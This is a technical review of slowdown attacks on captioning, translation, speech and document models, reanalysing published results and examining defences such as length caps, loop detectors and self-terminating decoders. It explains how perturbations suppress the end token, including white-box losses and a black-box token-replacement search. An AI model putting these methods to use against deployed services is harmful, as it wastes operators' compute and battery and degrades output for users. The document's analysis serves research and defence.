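The program lengthened captions on every network that Chen and colleagues attacked, whichever loss it used. They trained four captioning networks, each with a different convolutional encoder. They trained the ResNeXt and GoogLeNet networks on 6,000 photos from Flickr8k, a small captioning dataset, and the MobileNets and ResNet networks on 82,783 photos from MS COCO. For each dataset, one network had an LSTM decoder and the other had a plain recurrent decoder. It isn't clear which MS COCO network had which, because the paper's list of networks pairs MobileNets with the LSTM, but the plot labels in its appendix pair it with the plain recurrent decoder.

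Each attack ran for 1,000 rounds, with the perturbation limited to 40 in the L2 norm or 0.03 in the L-infinity norm, and captions were capped at 60 tokens. Chen and colleagues measured I-Loop, the percentage increase in decoder calls from the clean image to the adversarial one, and I-Latency, the percentage increase in running time, on one CPU (an Intel Xeon) and one GPU (an Nvidia 1080 Ti). The paper doesn't give the number of images. According to the anonymous reproduction notes, *NICGSlowDown [CVPR22]*, the released code attacks 1,000 images per network, uses greedy decoding, and times each caption over five runs on the GPU but only one on the CPU.

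| Encoder | Dataset | Norm | I-Loop (%) | CPU latency increase (%) | GPU latency increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | Flickr8k | L2 | 483.86 | 198.76 | 290.40 |
| ResNeXt | Flickr8k | L-infinity | 354.11 | 202.81 | 241.90 |
| GoogLeNet | Flickr8k | L2 | 481.32 | 87.37 | 223.38 |
| GoogLeNet | Flickr8k | L-infinity | 271.19 | 8.32 | 71.77 |
| MobileNets | MS COCO | L2 | 433.58 | 155.61 | 297.37 |
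| MobileNets | MS COCO | L-infinity | 379.81 | 90.73 | 211.41 |
| ResNet | MS COCO | L2 | 408.90 | 155.49 | 192.58 |
| ResNet | MS COCO | L-infinity | 115.02 | 21.45 | 55.36 |

The largest latency increase in these results is 297.37%, so the worst slowdown was about fourfold. The paper's abstract gives a latency increase of 483.86%, but that figure is the increase in decoder calls. Gu and colleagues repeat the error in their 2026 survey.

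The abstract's "up to" refers to the best combination of network and norm, not to the worst single image. The 483.86% figure has to be an average over many images, because no two whole numbers up to 60 differ by that percentage.

### Captions that ran into the cap

An increase of 483.86% means 5.84 times as many decoder calls. If every adversarial caption for the ResNeXt network reached 60 tokens, its clean captions averaged about 10.3 tokens (60/5.84), a normal length for a caption.

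There is good evidence that all of this network's captions reached the cap. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with three settings of the weight λ, and I-Loop under the L2 norm was 483.86% each time. With 1,000 images, shortening a single caption by one token would have changed that figure by about 0.01 percentage points. Three different searches are very unlikely to agree that closely unless something else fixed the result, as the cap would. For the other three networks, the L2 figures were identical at two settings and differed by no more than two percentage points at the third, so nearly all of their captions probably reached the cap as well.

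If both sets of captions in the L2 results hit the cap, the ResNeXt network's 484% is higher than the ResNet network's 409% only because its original captions were shorter, about 10.3 tokens instead of 11.8. The gap would then not show a difference in vulnerability.

The experiment also can't distinguish a caption that would have ended at token 61 from one that would never have ended. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack runs to the output limit, the reported factor depends mostly on the ratio of that limit, which the operator chooses, to the normal output length. With a cap of 30, the same images would have increased the ResNeXt network's decoder calls by 192%, and with a cap of 20 by 95%. With a cap of 120, the increase could have been anywhere from 484% to 1,068%, depending on how many captions would have continued past token 60. Chen and colleagues tried only one cap, so their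 results don't show how many would have.

The average caption lengths in the L-infinity results are below the 60-token cap, so they give more information about the attack, but they don't show how individual captions changed. On the ResNet network, adversarial captions averaged about 25 tokens. That average could result from moderate growth in most captions, or from 28% reaching the cap while the rest kept their normal length. If every caption either reached the cap or kept its normal length, the share reaching the cap would be 56% for GoogLeNet, 73% for ResNeXt and 88% for MobileNets.

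For an operator, a caption that merely doubles in length is much less of a problem than one that only the cap can stop. Chen and colleagues plot the spread of their measurements but don't report how many captions reached the cap. For text-only models, the more recent *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Thilakarathna, Sivaroopan and colleagues, 2025) reports a stall rate and other measures of when the model stops, as well as the factor by which its output grows.

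The faulty line in the reproduction notes may well be a copying error. It gives the penalty on perturbation size no influence on the search, so if the program had used it, changing λ should have made no difference. But on all four networks, the L-infinity slowdown shrank or stayed level as λ rose, which is the effect a heavier penalty should have. For ResNeXt, it fell from 360% to 354% to 344% across the three settings.

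### From decoder calls to seconds

On the GPU, the attack increased decoder calls 5.84 times but running time only 3.90 times, because part of the running time doesn't depend on the number of decoder calls. By the estimate in the first section, that fixed part was about 40% of the running time on clean images on the GPU and 59% on the CPU, and most of it was spent on the encoder.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the larger GPU figures that their attack is more effective on GPUs. A simpler explanation is that a GPU speeds up the encoder, which processes the whole image in parallel, much more than the decoder, which generates one token at a time. Decoding then takes a larger share of the time on a GPU, which would make the figures larger even though the attack adds the same number of decoder calls on both machines.

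These shares are rough because the timings are noisy. The decoding share should be the same for both norms, since the network and the clean images are the same. For GoogLeNet on the CPU, however, it comes to 18% under the L2 norm and 3% under L-infinity. A 3% share would mean that nearly quadrupling the decoder calls added only 8% to the running time, which is hard to believe. The ResNeXt results are similarly odd, with fewer decoder calls under L-infinity than under L2 but a slightly larger increase in CPU time.

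The comparison methods, JPEG compression and a smoothing method called total variation minimisation (TVM), work the same way whichever norm the attacker uses. The paper reports the same number of decoder calls for each method under both norms, so the latencies should also match, but they differ by up to 19 percentage points.

The GPU latencies are also consistently biased upward. Smoothing changed the number of decoder calls by less than 1% on every network, yet GPU latency apparently rose by 6% to 22%. All 48 GPU results for the comparison methods are increases, even where the captions got shorter. One possible cause is averaging percentages image by image, which overstates the mean when the individual timings are noisy. For the ResNeXt network, removing this bias would reduce the slowdown from 3.90 to about 3.4 times and put the fixed share nearer to half. The main finding still holds because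 the attack's effect is far larger than the noise, but I-Loop is the more reliable of the two measures, and the smaller CPU figures don't mean much.

### What happened to the captions

Chen and colleagues also scored the captions with BLEU, the measure of overlap with human captions.

| Encoder | BLEU on clean images | Fall under L2 (%) | Fall under L-infinity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 0.17 | 100.00 | 93.08 |
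| GoogLeNet | 0.20 | 99.02 | 90.94 |
| MobileNets | 0.10 | 98.77 | 90.95 |
| ResNet | 0.11 | 91.43 | 69.15 |

Some of this fall comes from length alone. BLEU measures the fraction of the caption's words and short phrases that also appear in the human captions, so padding lowers it. If the attack left a ten-token caption intact and added fifty tokens that matched nothing, the usual version of BLEU, which counts sequences of one to four words, would fall by about 86%. The L2 attacks lowered it by 91% to 100%, so they must also have destroyed most of the correct description. This fits the attack's dependency loss, which weakens every word in the current caption.

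The damage makes the attack easy to notice for anyone who reads the output. Someone who asks for a photo description and gets sixty words about something else will know something is wrong, even if the photo looks normal. DeepSloth, the earlier attack on multi-exit classifiers, could slow a network down while keeping most of its answers correct. Chen and colleagues didn't try to do the same for captions.

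The clean scores are also low. The two MS COCO networks scored worst, although they had about fourteen times as many training photos as the other two. They may have had too little training, and a network with low confidence in its word predictions could be easier to manipulate. The experiments don't include a strong captioning network that would settle this.

The reproduction notes partly support the Flickr8k results. Their author reran the released code on a rented graphics card, and BLEU fell by 100% for ResNeXt and 89% for GoogLeNet under the L2 norm. Under L-infinity, it fell by 69% for GoogLeNet, compared with 91% in the paper. The slowdown was again clear, but its size differed from the published result. The author attributes this to the different hardware, which could explain a change in latency but not in the number of decoder calls.

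### Whether attacks on accuracy also slow the network

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with six other ways of changing an image. Two are attacks on accuracy, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack (CW). The other four are corruptions that can occur without an attacker: quantization (coarser colour values), Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and smoothing. The sizes below are averages over the four networks, and each range gives the lowest and highest results among them.

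| Method | L2 size | I-Loop under L2 (%) | L-infinity size | I-Loop under L-infinity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 39.98 | 19 to 87 | 0.03 | −6 to 8 |
| CW | 0.04 | 3 to 11 | 0.04 | 37 to 74 |
| Quantization | 160.99 | −7 to 12 | 0.98 | −8 to 10 |
| Gaussian noise | 38.16 | 0 to 8 | 0.03 | −2 to 2 |
| JPEG | 160.96 | −6 to 2 | 0.93 | −6 to 2 |
| Smoothing (TVM) | 0.51 | −1 to 0 | 0.00 | −1 to 0 |
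| NICGSlowDown | 4.64 | 409 to 484 | 0.04 | 115 to 380 |

The L2 sizes are easier to interpret as an average change per pixel value. For a 256 by 256 pixel image in three colours, the size the code uses, NICGSlowDown's 4.64 corresponds to a typical change of about 2.7 brightness steps out of 255. PGD's 39.98 corresponds to 23 steps, which would be visible as grain. The strongest part of the comparison is that NICGSlowDown had a much greater effect with a perturbation less than an eighth the size.

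Other rows are less useful. Under the L2 norm, the CW perturbation was more than a hundred times smaller than NICGSlowDown's, so its weak effect there is little evidence of how much an accuracy attack of equal size could do. The perturbation sizes for quantization and JPEG are probably wrong. They would mean that typical pixel values moved by more than 90 steps and that some went almost from black to white, which ordinary JPEG compression doesn't do. The code may have compared images on two different scales.

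Chen and colleagues argue from these results that attacks on accuracy can damage the caption without reducing efficiency. This is true in some cases. Under the L-infinity norm, PGD shortened the MobileNets network's captions by 6%. But the same attack raised the ResNeXt network's decoder calls by 87% under the L2 norm. The CW attack under L-infinity lengthened captions on all four networks. This was the only case where an accuracy attack and NICGSlowDown made changes of about the same size. On the ResNet network, CW lengthened captions by 74%, compared with 115% for NICGSlowDown.

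This side effect isn't surprising. If an accuracy attack lowers the score of every token in the correct caption, it also lowers the end token's score at the point where that caption should stop. Chen and colleagues don't say what loss their two accuracy attacks used, so it is hard to know whether this happened. The results do support the weaker claim that an attacker who wants long captions can't rely on an accuracy attack and will do much better by targeting the end token.

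The attack had its smallest effect on the ResNet network, where its average perturbation was only 0.02, a third below the L-infinity budget. It exceeded that budget on the other three networks. The search may have stalled on the ResNet network, in which case 115% underestimates how vulnerable the network is.

The claim that people can't notice the perturbations rests on these sizes and on six randomly chosen images that the researchers inspected themselves. They didn't run a study with human viewers.

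### Transfer, access, transformers and defences

All of these attacks were white-box. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test transfer, so they can't say whether the attack works on a network whose parameters the attacker lacks. They argue that this is acceptable because the method is for evaluating robustness, which is reasonable for a developer testing their own network. But they motivate the work with the example of a blind person who depends on a captioning app while crossing a road. In that situation, the attacker would need the app's parameters and a way to alter the image between the camera and the network.

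The team could have run a first test of transfer with little extra computation, since it had four trained networks and a set of adversarial images for each, and running one network's images through another takes no further search. Attacks were also known to transfer between captioning networks. *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained a generator whose images caused wrong captions on networks with other designs and training data, and on a commercial captioning service. A slowdown is probably harder to transfer than a wrong caption, because the image has to keep the end token from being chosen at each of sixty steps, and the decoder stops the first time it is chosen.

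Black-box attacks can require different levels of access to a model. According to *ChronoPatch* (2026), the later black-box attack VLMInferSlow still needs the logits of the generated tokens, so an attacker who sees only the finished text could not use it.

Every decoder in the 2022 experiments was recurrent, although transformer captioners already existed and the paper cites one. Other researchers later adapted the attack to transformers, including the video language models in *VidDoS* (2026). The experiments used only greedy decoding. Beam search might make the attack easier, because the decoder continues until every candidate has ended, or harder, because the decoder compares whole captions and might find an ending that greedy decoding misses.

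Chen and colleagues tested no defences. They applied JPEG compression and smoothing, two possible defences, to clean images to see whether these would slow the network, but never to adversarial images to see whether the slowdown would survive. It might not have, because the perturbations were only a few brightness steps. Gu and colleagues report that JPEG compression removed most of the effect of several slowdown attacks on object detectors. They also describe an edge-cloud system where attackers who knew about such preprocessing defeated all twelve methods tested. In their September 2026 survey, it was still an open question whether cleaning up an image stops attacks that lengthen a model's output.

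## The same failure in translation, speech and document models, 2022 to 2024

NICGSlowDown alters an image to exploit the decoder's reliance on an end token. Translation and speech recognition models also rely on one. Later in 2022, Chen and the same four co-authors published NMTSloth, an attack on translation models. In their opening example, adding the letter "b" to one word of a German sentence makes a popular German-to-English translator take 20.382 seconds instead of 0.876, about 23 times as long.

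### Changing one word of a sentence

NMTSloth has the same goal as the captioning attack, but it limits the number of changes to the sentence (one to three) instead of the size of a perturbation. It tries to lower this quantity:

f = (1/n) Σᵢ [ pᵢ(EOS) + pᵢ(oᵢ) ]

This is the sum of the end token's probability and the probability of the token the decoder currently chooses, averaged over all steps. The program quoted in the reproduction notes for NICGSlowDown adds the same two probabilities. That makes it more likely that the team attacked captions this way rather than with the logit losses in the captioning paper.

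A word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so the attack uses gradients only to narrow the search. It calculates how f changes with each input token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and picks the most influential token. Then it tries inserting a character, swapping in another token from the vocabulary, or substituting a word that keeps the sentence grammatical, such as "remember" for "know". Inserting one of 62 letters or digits at any position in an eight-letter word gives 558 candidates. The attack runs the translator on the candidates and keeps the one with the longest output. This took 7.5 to 106 seconds per sentence on average.

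The published rule picks the replacement token with the largest estimated increase in f, although the attack is supposed to lower f. This is probably a sign error, like the one in the captioning algorithm.

Chen and colleagues attacked three public translators, using 1,000 sentences for each. The table shows the average percentage increase in CPU running time after one change to a sentence and after three.

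| Translator | Length cap | Characters inserted | Tokens replaced | Words replaced, grammar kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 765 / 2,016 | 3,154 / 4,681 | 147 / 878 |
| T5 (Google) | 200 | 191 / 233 | 352 / 377 | 86 / 91 |
| AllenAI | 200 | 27 / 85 | 49 / 68 | 86 / 165 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase from a single change as 85% to 3,153%. The upper figure is for the Helsinki translator with one token replaced. The range omits two lower averages for the AllenAI translator, 27% and 49%.

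The Helsinki translator's much larger increases are partly due to its higher cap. With three tokens replaced, it made about 40 times as many decoder calls as before. Its cap limited outputs to 512 tokens, so its normal translations must have averaged fewer than 13. A cap of 200 would have prevented much of that growth. The cap doesn't explain why the AllenAI translator slowed down so much less than T5, since both had the same cap.

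These experiments also help answer whether beam search makes the attack easier or harder, which the captioning experiments left open. Chen and colleagues tested beam widths from one to five. The attack was slightly stronger with a width of one, which is greedy decoding, but still caused large slowdowns with wider beams.

Four existing methods for finding translation errors increased the number of decoder calls by at most 20%. As with captions, inputs that cause errors don't reliably produce longer outputs.

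The team also ran T5 on a Samsung phone. Three hundred translations of a sentence with one inserted character used 30% of the battery, while the original sentence used less than 1%.

Unlike the captioning paper, this one includes a defence. Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise attacked sentences from the encoder's output. The encoder runs only once per sentence, before the computationally intensive decoding begins, so the system could reject attacked sentences early. The classifier was 87% accurate in the worst case and at least 98% accurate in all the others, and it added less than 1% to the computation. However, the training and test sentences came from the same attack, and nobody tested an attack against both the translator and the classifier at once.

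### How high developers set the cap

A lower cap would be a simpler defence. Chen and colleagues looked for the caps set in 1,455 public translation models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They obtained 1,438 configuration files, of which 1,400 stated a cap, and 97.86% of these set it between 500 and 600 tokens. None set a limit on running time.

A single developer's default could account for much of this uniformity. Eight of the ten most downloaded models came from Helsinki-NLP, and all eight had a cap of 512.

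Chen and colleagues argue that low caps are impractical because translation lengths vary so much. In a collection of United Nations documents, the median Russian translation of a Chinese sentence had a length of 42, so a cap of 42 would truncate about half of the translations. That is a reason to avoid a cap near the median, but the longest translation in the set had a length of 180. If the paper measured length in tokens, a cap of 200 would have left all of them intact and cut the worst case by more than half compared with 512. Scaling the cap to input length would help less, because some Russian translations were 13.75 times as long as the Chinese originals.

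### More models and less access

The arXiv address of the NMTSloth paper now leads to *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024), a longer version with a different first author and a much larger survey. The survey covers 20,543 configuration files for text-to-text models, including many that don't translate. Of these files, 14,266 stated a cap. The caps ranged from 8 to 16,896 tokens, and 63% were above 300. A model without a stated cap uses the software library's default of 20 tokens, which is safe from this attack but too short for most uses.

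The new version attacks nine models instead of three. Six translate text, two finish partial sentences, and one, CodeGen, writes code. Like most large language models, CodeGen and one of the sentence models have no separate encoder. In one example, adding the letter "H" to a request raised CodeGen's running time from 0.58 to 9.13 seconds. *LLMEffiChecker* therefore supports a claim in the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) that the method extends to any language model with a decoder.

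The abstract reports an average latency increase of 325% to 3,244% for one change, while the results section reports 100% to 776% for the six translators. Neither range is comparable with NMTSloth's 85% to 3,153%, which covers three models. The results for individual models are more useful. For example, Facebook's English-to-German translator made only 19% to 76% more decoder calls, depending on the type and number of changes.

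The most important addition is a black-box attack that needs only the model's output. It deletes each token of the sentence in turn to find the one whose removal changes the output length most. It then tries replacements for that token and keeps the one that produces the longest output. Replacing one token increased the Helsinki translator's decoder calls by 2,557%, compared with 2,698% for the white-box attack. The black-box attack did slightly better than the white-box attack on T5 (319% against 307%) and much better on the AllenAI translator (71% against 25%).

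Gradients therefore seem to add little for text. Both versions end by running the model on many candidates and keeping the one that produces the longest output, and this trial and error may explain most of the attack's effect. Images have no such short list of candidates, so these results don't show that a captioning attack would work equally well without access to the model's parameters.

### Speech recognition

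An audio recording, like an image, is a set of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) applied slowdown attacks to speech recognition. Four of the five members of the captioning team, including Haque and Chen, co-wrote the paper.

Haque and colleagues attacked only speech recognisers that generate tokens until they produce an end token. CTC models, another kind of recogniser, produce a fixed number of tokens for a recording and then delete the unneeded ones, so an attacker can't make them run longer by delaying an end token.

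Their loss is

L_EOS = (1/n) Σᵢ lᵢ(EOS) + qₙ

The sum averages the end token's score over all steps. The new term, qₙ, is the probability of the second most likely token at the last step, where the end token is the most likely. SlothSpeech uses this term, which is meant to promote that second token, in place of NICGSlowDown's dependency loss, which weakens every word in the caption. It concentrates on the step where the output would stop and isn't designed to change the words before it.

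The paper again has sign errors. Minimising the printed loss would make the competitor less likely, but the text describes making it more likely. The published algorithm also adds the gradient where it should subtract it.

The search runs for 100 rounds, a tenth as many as for captions. It keeps the recording that has produced the longest output so far, whereas NICGSlowDown returns its last image.

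Haque and colleagues tested three models on three speech datasets. The output cap was 1,001 tokens, except for Speech2Text2 on OpenSLR and VCTK, where they lowered it to about 500 because longer outputs overloaded the GPU. The table shows the average number of output tokens before and after the attack, with perturbations measured by the L2 norm.

| Model | LibriSpeech | OpenSLR | VCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
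| Speech2Text | 22 → 1,001 | 91 → 1,001 | 22 → 1,001 |
| Speech2Text2 | 24 → 153 | 24 → 316 | 18 → 261 |
| Whisper | 23 → 43 | 22 → 37 | 18 → 32 |

Speech2Text reached the cap on every recording. On LibriSpeech, its average running time rose about 40-fold, from 0.22 to 8.7 seconds, and its output length rose about 45-fold. By the formula T = a + bN, decoding therefore took about 88% of the running time on clean recordings, compared with an estimated 41% to 60% for the captioning network.

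Whisper's output less than doubled on average, although one attacked VCTK recording produced 441 tokens. The paper doesn't explain why the increase was so small. The model may be harder to attack, or 100 rounds may have been too few. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which attacks newer speech language models, attributes weak results in earlier audio attacks to overly simple loss functions.

Haque and colleagues didn't ask people whether they could hear the perturbations, which were about as large as the random noise used for comparison. This noise usually had little effect, but it made Speech2Text reach the cap on at least one VCTK recording. Speech2Text also reached the cap on at least one unaltered OpenSLR recording.

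### Document models that loop without an attack

Runaway output on unaltered inputs is a familiar problem in document-reading models. Nougat converts an image of a page from a scientific paper into formatted text, including equations and tables. It has the same basic design as a transformer captioner and generates at most 4,096 tokens. Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues (2023) found in *Nougat* that the model sometimes repeats the same sentence over and over and can't recover.

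The model got stuck repeating itself on 1.5% of the test pages, and more often on documents unlike its training data. On pages in non-Latin scripts, it began repeating immediately. The loop usually began after a mistake; on one page of an old textbook, it followed a comma where the model should have written a full stop. Some loops are hard to detect by comparing text, because the model may alternate between two sentences while changing a few words, or number the repeated entries in a list of references.

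Blecher and colleagues detect loops from the logits. They record the highest logit at each step and compute its variance within a window of 15 tokens. This variance keeps changing in normal text but settles down in a loop. If the variance of these window variances falls below 6.75 and stays there until the end, they count the page as repetitive. To stop a loop while the model is still writing, they apply half that threshold to the last 200 tokens. Such a detector could end some slowdown attacks early, but probably not one that produces varied nonsense.

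Blecher and colleagues also made loops rarer by replacing some tokens in the training text with random ones, which taught the model to continue correctly after a wrong token. This reduced failed page conversions on unfamiliar documents by 32%, but they still describe repetition as the main unsolved problem.

Later measurements suggest repetition affected more than 1.5% of pages. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of logit test in *LOCR* to Nougat and to their own model, LOCR, which builds on Nougat. The table shows the percentage of pages with repetition.

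| Model | arXiv papers | Quantum physics papers | Marketing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nougat (larger version) | 4.4 | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| LOCR, no penalty for rereading | 7.5 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| LOCR, with penalty | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

A low failure rate per page can still affect many papers, since each has many pages. Nougat failed on at least one page in 28% of the arXiv papers, 55% of the quantum physics papers and 60% of the marketing papers.

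Sun and colleagues traced the loops to the decoder's attention, which failed to focus on the right part of the page when the layout was complicated. Their model, LOCR, predicts the next token's position on the page as well as the token itself. This didn't help until they added a penalty for returning to places the model had already read. The remedy suits documents because each token has its own spot on the page, which the model doesn't need to read twice. Captions lack this correspondence, since several words may describe the same part of the image.

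### No deliberate slowdown of document models

Searches of arXiv turn up no deliberate slowdown attack on Nougat or two related models, Donut, which reads documents, and TrOCR, which reads lines of text. Published attacks on such models aim to produce wrong output. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) changes the text that TrOCR recognises, and *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) forges answers to questions about documents. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026) attacks a newer document reader, MinerU2.5, and likewise measures errors in the text.

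The closest case was accidental. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to corrupt the output of DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model for reading documents, using only the text it returned. On one demonstration page, the output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model fell into a loop. The altered image had gone through high-quality JPEG compression, so compression doesn't always prevent this failure. This was the most striking of the demonstration pages, though, and another page's output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters. In the formal test, none of the nine pages met the threshold for a successful attack, which was based on wrong text, not length.

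A slowdown attack could lengthen Nougat's output by a smaller factor than a captioning network's. An average page already takes about 1,400 tokens, so reaching the cap of 4,096 would make the output only about three times as long. An attacker might not need to compute a perturbation, since an ordinary page in a non-Latin script might be enough if there is no loop detector.

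## Which features of the decoder made the attack possible

Captioning, translation, speech and document models take different inputs, but their decoders all stop in the same way and can all run on to the length cap. The cause therefore probably lies in the decoder. Six of its features could contribute: it learns when to stop, its length cap is far above the normal output length, it takes its own tokens as input, it receives information from the image at every step, it is trained only on short captions, and it tends to repeat itself.

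Only two of these features are clearly necessary. The decoder must have a stop signal that the attacker can delay, and its length cap must leave room for the caption to grow. The other four affect how easily an image can delay that signal. The evidence on those four is weaker because Chen and colleagues didn't remove one feature at a time from an otherwise identical captioning network.

### A stop signal that the network learns

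Suppose a decoder draws each token at random from the full set of probabilities, and the end token has the same probability q at every step. The chance that the caption is still unfinished after n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the average length is 1/q tokens. With a cap of M tokens, the average becomes

(1 − (1 − q)ᴹ) / q

| Probability of the end token at each step | Average length, no cap | Average length, cap of 60 | Average length, cap of 512 | Unfinished after 60 steps |
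|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 45 | 99 | 55% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 58 | 401 | 94% |

A small change in the end token's score has a large effect on output length. Lowering its probability from 0.10 to 0.01 makes the uncapped output ten times as long, which requires lowering its logit by only 2.4 if the other logits stay the same.

In a real captioning network the end token's probability varies, but the calculation still applies from the point where the caption would normally end. If an attack holds that probability at 0.01 after that point, the caption continues for another 100 tokens on average, unless it reaches the cap first.

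An adversarial image cannot lengthen the output of a decoder whose output length is fixed in advance. If the decoder must write exactly 12 tokens, the image can only change which tokens it writes. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested something close to this in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*. They trained some networks without an end token, let them write past the required length, and then used the correct answer to find the best place to cut each output. In practice the correct answer isn't available, and they acknowledge that such a network is "not usable by itself".

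Something else would have to supply the length. A separate network could predict it from the image, but an attacker could then try to raise the prediction, and the slowdown would be limited only by the largest length the network can output. Alternatively, a separate classifier could use the decoder's hidden state to determine when to stop. Newman and colleagues trained one for strings of nested brackets, and it was 90% to 100% accurate at identifying where a string could end, even in strings ten times as long as those in training. An attacker could also target such a classifier in a captioning model, because the hidden state depends on the image.

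### Greedy decoding needs only one more probable word

The averages in the table apply to random sampling. Chen and colleagues used greedy decoding, which ends the caption only when the end token is the most probable token. If the end token's probability is 0.10 at every step, the caption either ends immediately, because no word has a higher probability, or never ends, because some word always has a higher one.

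Greedy decoding is easier to attack than sampling in one respect, because it continues as soon as another token is more probable than the end token. At step 6 of the example "a brown dog runs outside", this requires lowering the end token's logit by slightly more than 4.5. The end token still has a probability of about 0.10 after that drop, so a decoder that samples from the full vocabulary would stop after another ten tokens on average if that probability stayed the same. Lowering the probability to 0.01 would require a total drop of 6.9.

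Nucleus sampling falls between the two, because it can exclude the end token. With a threshold of 0.9, if one word has a probability of 0.92 and the end token has 0.05, the decoder always picks that word. The end token can be picked only when the words ranked above it have a combined probability below 0.9.

### Why common decoding methods can run forever

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) formalized this weakness in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. They call a network consistent if it gives zero probability to infinitely long outputs. Their definition of a recurrent language model covers transformers as well as plain recurrent networks and LSTMs.

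Most practical networks are provably consistent, meaning that sampling from the full vocabulary eventually ends with probability 1. If the numbers in the hidden state can't exceed some fixed size, the logits are bounded too, so softmax gives the end token at least some small probability ξ at every step. The chance of passing t steps without an end token is then at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

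Even if decoding is guaranteed to end eventually, it can take a very long time. If all logits lay between −10 and 10, and the vocabulary had the 11,569 tokens of the MS COCO captioning networks, the lowest possible end-token probability would be about 2 in 10 trillion. If an attacker could push it that low, the guarantee would not limit the attack in practice.

The guarantee also fails for any decoding method that leaves out part of the vocabulary at each step. Greedy decoding, beam search and nucleus sampling all do this, as does top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens. Welleck and colleagues proved this by constructing a consistent network with which these methods never stop. They chose its weights so that every word always has a positive logit and the end token always has a negative one. The end token is therefore always the least probable, and a method that leaves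 out at least the least probable token can never choose it.

This theorem shows what some network could do, not what trained networks usually do. Welleck and colleagues chose the network's weights so that decoding never ends. For their attack, Chen and colleagues instead left trained networks unchanged and looked for an image that has this effect.

Welleck and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on ordinary text. They gave each network the first ten tokens of a Wikipedia sentence and let it continue. They counted an output as endless if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. The table shows the percentage of endless outputs, averaged over ten trained copies of each network.

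| Decoding method | Plain recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the full vocabulary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Greedy | 12.35 | 1.53 |
| Beam search, 2 candidates | 1.38 | 0.07 |
| Beam search, 4 candidates | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

These inputs were unaltered, so a greedy decoder can keep generating text past the point where it should stop even without an attack. An attacker may only have to alter an image enough to trigger this existing failure.

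The beam search results understate the risk because the search in these tests stopped as soon as one candidate contained an end token. By the usual definition, beam search continues until all candidates have ended.

The failure was more common in GPT-2, a transformer language model from 2019. Welleck and colleagues trained its smallest version further on Wikipedia text. With greedy decoding and a limit of 500 tokens, it reached the limit on 37.91% of inputs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 12.35%, because the limit was lower and the training data differed, but it shows that transformer decoders can have the problem too.

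### A decoder that has to stop

One repair is to add the end token to the candidates at every step of top-k or nucleus sampling. This restores the guarantee that the output will eventually end, but the output can still be very long. If an attack has pushed the end token's probability down to 0.0001 at each step, the average output would be 10,000 tokens long, so in practice the length cap would stop it first.

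Welleck and colleagues' other repair, a self-terminating decoder, is stronger because it forces the probability of the end token upward. Let eₜ be that probability at step t. The decoder computes it as

eₜ = 1 − sₜ × (1 − eₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ comes from the hidden state and can take any value from 0 to 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the programmer chooses. The words share the remaining probability. The chance of continuing, 1 − eₜ, therefore falls by at least the fraction ε at every step, and after n steps

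eₙ ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

Once the end token's probability exceeds one half, no word can have a higher one, and greedy decoding must stop. This happens after at most

ln 2 / −ln(1 − ε)

steps. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. With ε = 0.001 it is 693. Beam search with k candidates needs at most k further steps.

The bound holds whatever the hidden state contains, so no adversarial image could make the decoder exceed it. Welleck and colleagues tested the decoder only on ordinary text. With ε = 0.0025, which gives a bound of 277 steps, the share of GPT-2 outputs reaching 500 tokens fell from 37.91% to zero.

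The tradeoff was worse prediction, measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25. The LSTM's rose from 178 to 186 with ε = 0.001 and to 220 with ε = 0.01.

The trade-off is worse for captions because they are so short. Under greedy decoding, ε = 0.01 would not have protected the networks in the 2022 attack, since its bound of 69 steps is above their cap of 60. A bound of 30 steps requires ε = 0.023, which would give the end token a probability of at least 0.21 at step 10, whether or not the sentence was complete.

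Under full sampling, the same mechanism takes effect much sooner because the decoder can stop at any step where the end token has some probability. With ε = 0.01, at least half of all outputs would end within 12 tokens. That would prevent most slowdowns but would also cut off many normal captions. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) later dropped the requirement that the end token's probability rise at every step, which should fit ordinary sentences better.

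### A cap far above the normal length

The cap on output length determines how much an attacker gains by delaying the end token, though it doesn't make the token easier to delay. The simplest defence is therefore a lower cap, but Chen and colleagues rejected this in both their captioning and their translation papers because normal outputs vary too much in length. They also point out that a high cap adds no computation on ordinary inputs, since the decoder produces the end token long before it reaches the cap. Developers who aren't thinking about attacks thus have no reason to lower it.

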